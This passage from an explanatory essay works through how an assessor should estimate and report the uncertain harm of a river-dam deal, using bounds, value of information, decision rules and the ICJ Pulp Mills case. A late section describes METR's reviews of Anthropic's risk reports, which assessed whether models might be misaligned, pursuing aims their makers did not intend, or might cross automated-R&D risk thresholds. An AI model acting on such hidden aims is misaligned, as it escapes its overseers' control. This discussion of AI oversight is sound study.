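The threefold limit narrows the range most, but it has the least evidence behind it. If the assessor chose a limit of 2.3 instead, the range would shrink to between 340 and 423 and exclude the true harm of 480. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off the economist Charles Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. If the report shows the range with and without each assumption, a reader who doubts an assumption can use the wider range.

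Even the opening assumption can fail if the outside state is hiding how quickly its capital would run out of water. Its cost figure may then be too low, and 1,800 would no longer be a ceiling.

The report can also give the break-even cost for each flow cut. At a 12% cut, the deal is worthwhile if each percentage point costs less than 50. At a 4% cut, the limit is 150, so the deal would be worthwhile even using the outside state's own cost figure.

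### Which measurement is worth most?

A measurement is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the assessor treats every flow cut from 4% to 20% as equally likely, and does the same for every cost from 20 to 90. The average harm is 12 × 55 = 660, so without more information it would reject the deal.

If the assessor could learn the size of the flow cut before deciding, it would approve the deal for any cut below about 10.9%. There is a 43% chance that the cut is that small, and the average gain would then be 190, so the information is worth about 82. If it learned the cost per point instead, it would approve the deal for any cost below 50. The chance of that is also 43%, and the average gain would be 180, so this information is worth about 77.

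Learning the flow cut is worth only slightly more than learning the cost, and a free fact can reverse that order. Once the assessor knows that the cut can't exceed 15%, the average harm falls to about 523 and the assessor would approve the deal without further study. Learning the cost is then worth about 49, and learning the flow cut about 42.

The cost survey is also more practical, because surveyors can visit the farms, wells and fisheries now. A gauge can settle the baseline but not the forecast, since nobody can measure the cut caused by a dam that doesn't exist yet.

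### Choosing without the missing facts

*Regret* is how much less a choice delivers than the best choice would have. If the assessor approves the deal and the harm is 1,800, the regret is 1,200. If it rejects the deal and the harm is 80, the regret is 520. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the assessor chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, so here it rejects the deal. If the survey had put the cost at 40, the regrets would be 200 for approval and 440 for rejection, and the assessor would approve the deal.

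The rule is attractive when nobody trusts anyone's probabilities, because it doesn't need any. But with only two options, it amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with 600. The midpoint of 80 and 1,800 is 940, the same simple average that favoured whoever told the bigger lie. The outside state could block the deal by claiming any figure above 1,120.

The upstream states could manipulate the rule too, by adding an option that nobody wants. Suppose they also propose a bigger scheme worth 1,600, with two and a half times the original deal's harm. If the harm is at the low end, the bigger scheme gains 1,400, so rejecting everything has a regret of 1,400. The original deal's greatest regret is still 1,200 and the bigger scheme's is 2,900, so the rule now selects the original deal, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

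An *expected-value* rule approves the deal if the average harm is below 600, and that average depends on the prior. Treating all flow cuts and costs in the range as equally likely gave 660, a rejection. An assessor could just as reasonably assume that a cut between 4% and 8% is as likely as one between 8% and 16%, and make the same kind of assumption about the cost. The average harm is then about 463, and the deal passes. Both priors look neutral, but the choice between them determines whether the deal is approved.

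Both rules add up gains and losses across states, so they can favour a deal that leaves the outside state 480 worse off with no compensation. A stricter rule would reject any deal whose worst case is a net loss, but the outside state could then veto a deal just by claiming a large enough loss. The assessor should run the expected-value rule with several priors and report whether the result is the same for each. If the results differ, the evidence can't settle the matter, and the governments have to decide which risk to take.

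### Who has to prove it?

Courts often handle missing facts by deciding in advance which side loses if neither can prove its case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, did this in a case between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2005 Uruguay authorised a very large pulp mill on the River Uruguay, which forms the border between the two countries, and the mill began operating in November 2007, according to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010). Argentina had sued in 2006, arguing that Uruguay had skipped the procedure in their 1975 river treaty and that the mill would pollute the river.

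In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice ruled for Argentina on procedure but against it on pollution. Argentina had wanted Uruguay to share the burden of proof. The majority found nothing in the treaty that placed the burden equally on both sides, and held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden, so Argentina had to prove its own claims.

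Both governments had submitted a vast amount of scientific evidence from experts they had hired. The majority declined to rank these studies by reliability and said it would weigh the evidence itself. But it objected that some of the experts had addressed the court as counsel for the governments, so the other side could not question them. International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in pulp mills dispute* reports that the judges would have preferred them to testify as witnesses.

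Two judges thought this criticism was too easy on the Court itself. In *Joint dissenting opinion Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), they called the Court's handling of the science methodologically flawed. They argued that judges can't tell without help whether a river needs a two- or three-dimensional model, or what chain of causes leads to an algal bloom. The majority had nonetheless required Argentina to prove claims that the judges couldn't fully understand. The dissenters said they could not assess either side's evidence, and they did not conclude that Argentina was right.

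Al-Khasawneh and Simma pointed to two powers the Court had not used. It could have asked the parties to bring experts for questioning, or appointed its own under Article 50 of its Statute. The parties could then have commented on the appointed experts' findings, though not cross-examined the experts. The Court had used this power before, as in 1948, when it asked three naval experts whether Albania could have seen mines being laid off its coast. Al-Khasawneh and Simma also objected to "experts fantômes", specialists the Court consults without telling the parties. An AI system that advises negotiators in private would be in much the same position, because the outside state could not answer an analysis it never saw.

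The Court has used Article 50 again since, sending two experts in 2016 to examine the coast where Costa Rica meets Nicaragua.

Failing to prove harm is different from proving there is none, but readers easily miss the difference. EPOnline's *ICJ* (2010) ran the headline "Uruguay's Paper Pulp Mill Is Not Polluting the River" and said the judgment vindicated Uruguay's assurances. It also said the Court relied on independent monitoring by experts from the International Finance Corporation. The Corporation had lent money to the project, so it had its own stake, although a lender may also want early warning of trouble.

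In the river deal, the burden of proof would decide the case, because neither side knows both the flow cut and the cost. The assessor could instead make each side document the factor it knows, and use the opponent's figure if it doesn't:

- If both sides document their factors, the harm is 12 × 40 = 480 and the deal passes.
- If the upstream states keep their schedules secret, it is 20 × 40 = 800 and the deal fails.
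- If the outside state refuses a survey, it is 12 × 20 = 240, which weakens its case.

Under this rule, both sides have a reason to open their files. A poor state with no records would lose even if it were honest, so someone has to pay for its survey.

The standard of proof also matters. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* argues that Argentina should have to establish its facts only on the balance of probabilities, meaning as more likely true than not. Even this modest standard can conflict with an expected-value rule. With the prior that gave an average harm of 660, the chance that the harm exceeds 600 is only 48%, so the outside state would fail to prove its case. Yet the deal does more harm than good on average, because the possible harms extend much further above 600 than below it.

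A procedural duty also needs a penalty for breaking it. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina, but the majority's only remedy was to declare the breach. McDermott criticised this in a Boston College law review. A government that expects only a declaration has little reason to hand over evidence early.

### Deciding later

The governments could also agree to start cautiously and use measurements to settle the argument. They might share a set of gauges, fill one dam before the other, and renegotiate the deal if the flow falls by more than an agreed amount.

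Monitoring can take a long time. Suppose that natural flow varies from one dry season to the next with a standard deviation of 10%, and that everyone accepts the baseline. Distinguishing a 12% cut in flow from the forecast 4% cut with 95% confidence then takes about six dry seasons. If the states fill only half the storage at first, the gap between the forecasts halves and the wait rises to about 24 seasons. A second gauge above the dams would shorten the wait. If it reduced the unexplained variation to 3%, one season would be enough with the full storage and three with half.

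Starting small also limits regret. If gain and harm both shrink in proportion, building about 30% of the scheme cuts the greatest possible regret to 363, which is lower than under either full approval or rejection. But they may not, because a single dam can block nearly all the migrating fish.

A clause that reopens the deal may take effect too late. Suppose the 600 is what remains after spending 500 on construction, and the harm turns out to be 700. The states should never have built the dams, but closing them now would give up 1,100 to avoid 700 in harm, so a fresh review would probably favor keeping them running. The clause should therefore set the remedy in advance, such as an automatic release of water or a payment under an indemnity. It also needs the right threshold, which depends on how much harm each percentage point of the cut does. The limit is a 12% cut if each point does 50 in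 harm, but below 7% if each does 90.

None of this works if the harm can't be undone. By the time counts of a migratory fish fall below a threshold, there may be too few left to breed, and returning the water won't rebuild a delta that has washed away. The delay then has to come before construction. The cost survey was worth about 49 when the assessor would otherwise have approved the deal, so waiting for the survey is worthwhile if it and the delay together cost less than that.

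Shared monitoring also fails if the monitor has a stake. An operator who knows the inspection dates can release extra water on those days, and an outside state can pump water out upstream of a gauge on its own territory. A joint commission that decides by consensus may never agree that anyone has crossed the threshold. Gauges that send unedited readings to both sides at once and triggers that need no vote are both harder to manipulate.

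### When the assessor works for one side

The assessor also has a conflict of interest, because the negotiating states hire it, choose what it reads and can drop it if they dislike a draft. They could also commission five assessments in private and publish only the lowest. If honest estimates vary around 620 with a standard deviation of 100, the lowest of five will be about 504 on average, which is low enough to turn a rejection into an approval. The outside state can't correct for this unless it knows how many assessments they commissioned.

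AI companies have a similar relationship with the groups that review their safety claims, and some of these reviews show how to disclose it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the AI company Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began one review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by disclosing that they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". They added that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, that it had redacted nothing, and that its feedback had not changed their conclusions.

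They also separated their best guess from their assessment of the evidence. They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic said, but judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. An earlier review by METR (2026) likewise agreed with a conclusion but did not think the evidence established it. An assessor could do the same in the river deal by writing that the harm is probably below 600 but that the submissions don't establish this.

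Disclosing a veto doesn't remove its effect, because readers see only the reviews that the client allowed. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. The same report notes that the companies still choose their reviewers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

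However, redaction makes an evaluation harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this about METR's work, though he defended the company's redactions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders can then judge the evaluators too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

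In the river deal, the assessor should give the outside state its range and assumptions, along with:

- who paid for the assessment and who wrote the instructions
- which documents it asked for and did not get
- whether the clients could edit or block the report, and whether they did
- how many other assessments the clients commissioned, or that they would not say
- whether any conclusion depends on material it had to withhold

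Confidentiality has to protect the outside state as well. If that state reveals how many weeks of water its capital has in reserve, the assessor shouldn't pass the figure to the governments that will control the dams. It may be able to use the figure and report only the resulting range, but a very narrow range could let a reader work out the figure.

The assessor should settle these terms before it reads anything. If the clients refuse them, it can still give private advice, but it should not let them present that advice as an independent assessment. Leaking the report to the outside state would be a poor remedy, because later clients would withhold their documents.

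Sometimes the assessor should decline to give a figure. If the range includes 600 and no assumption that both sides accept puts it clearly above or below that number, a central estimate would only give the clients a number to quote without its range. If nobody has heard from the outside state, the assessor may not even have an upper limit.

But if a deal can go ahead when the assessor refuses to give a conclusion, the upstream states can get their way by withholding evidence. The governments should agree at the start that the deal waits if the assessor can't reach a conclusion. When the assessor refuses, it should say what evidence is missing and who has it. In the river deal, it could write that the harm is at least 80, and that it can't set an upper limit because the upstream ministry withheld the release schedules and nobody has surveyed the farms.
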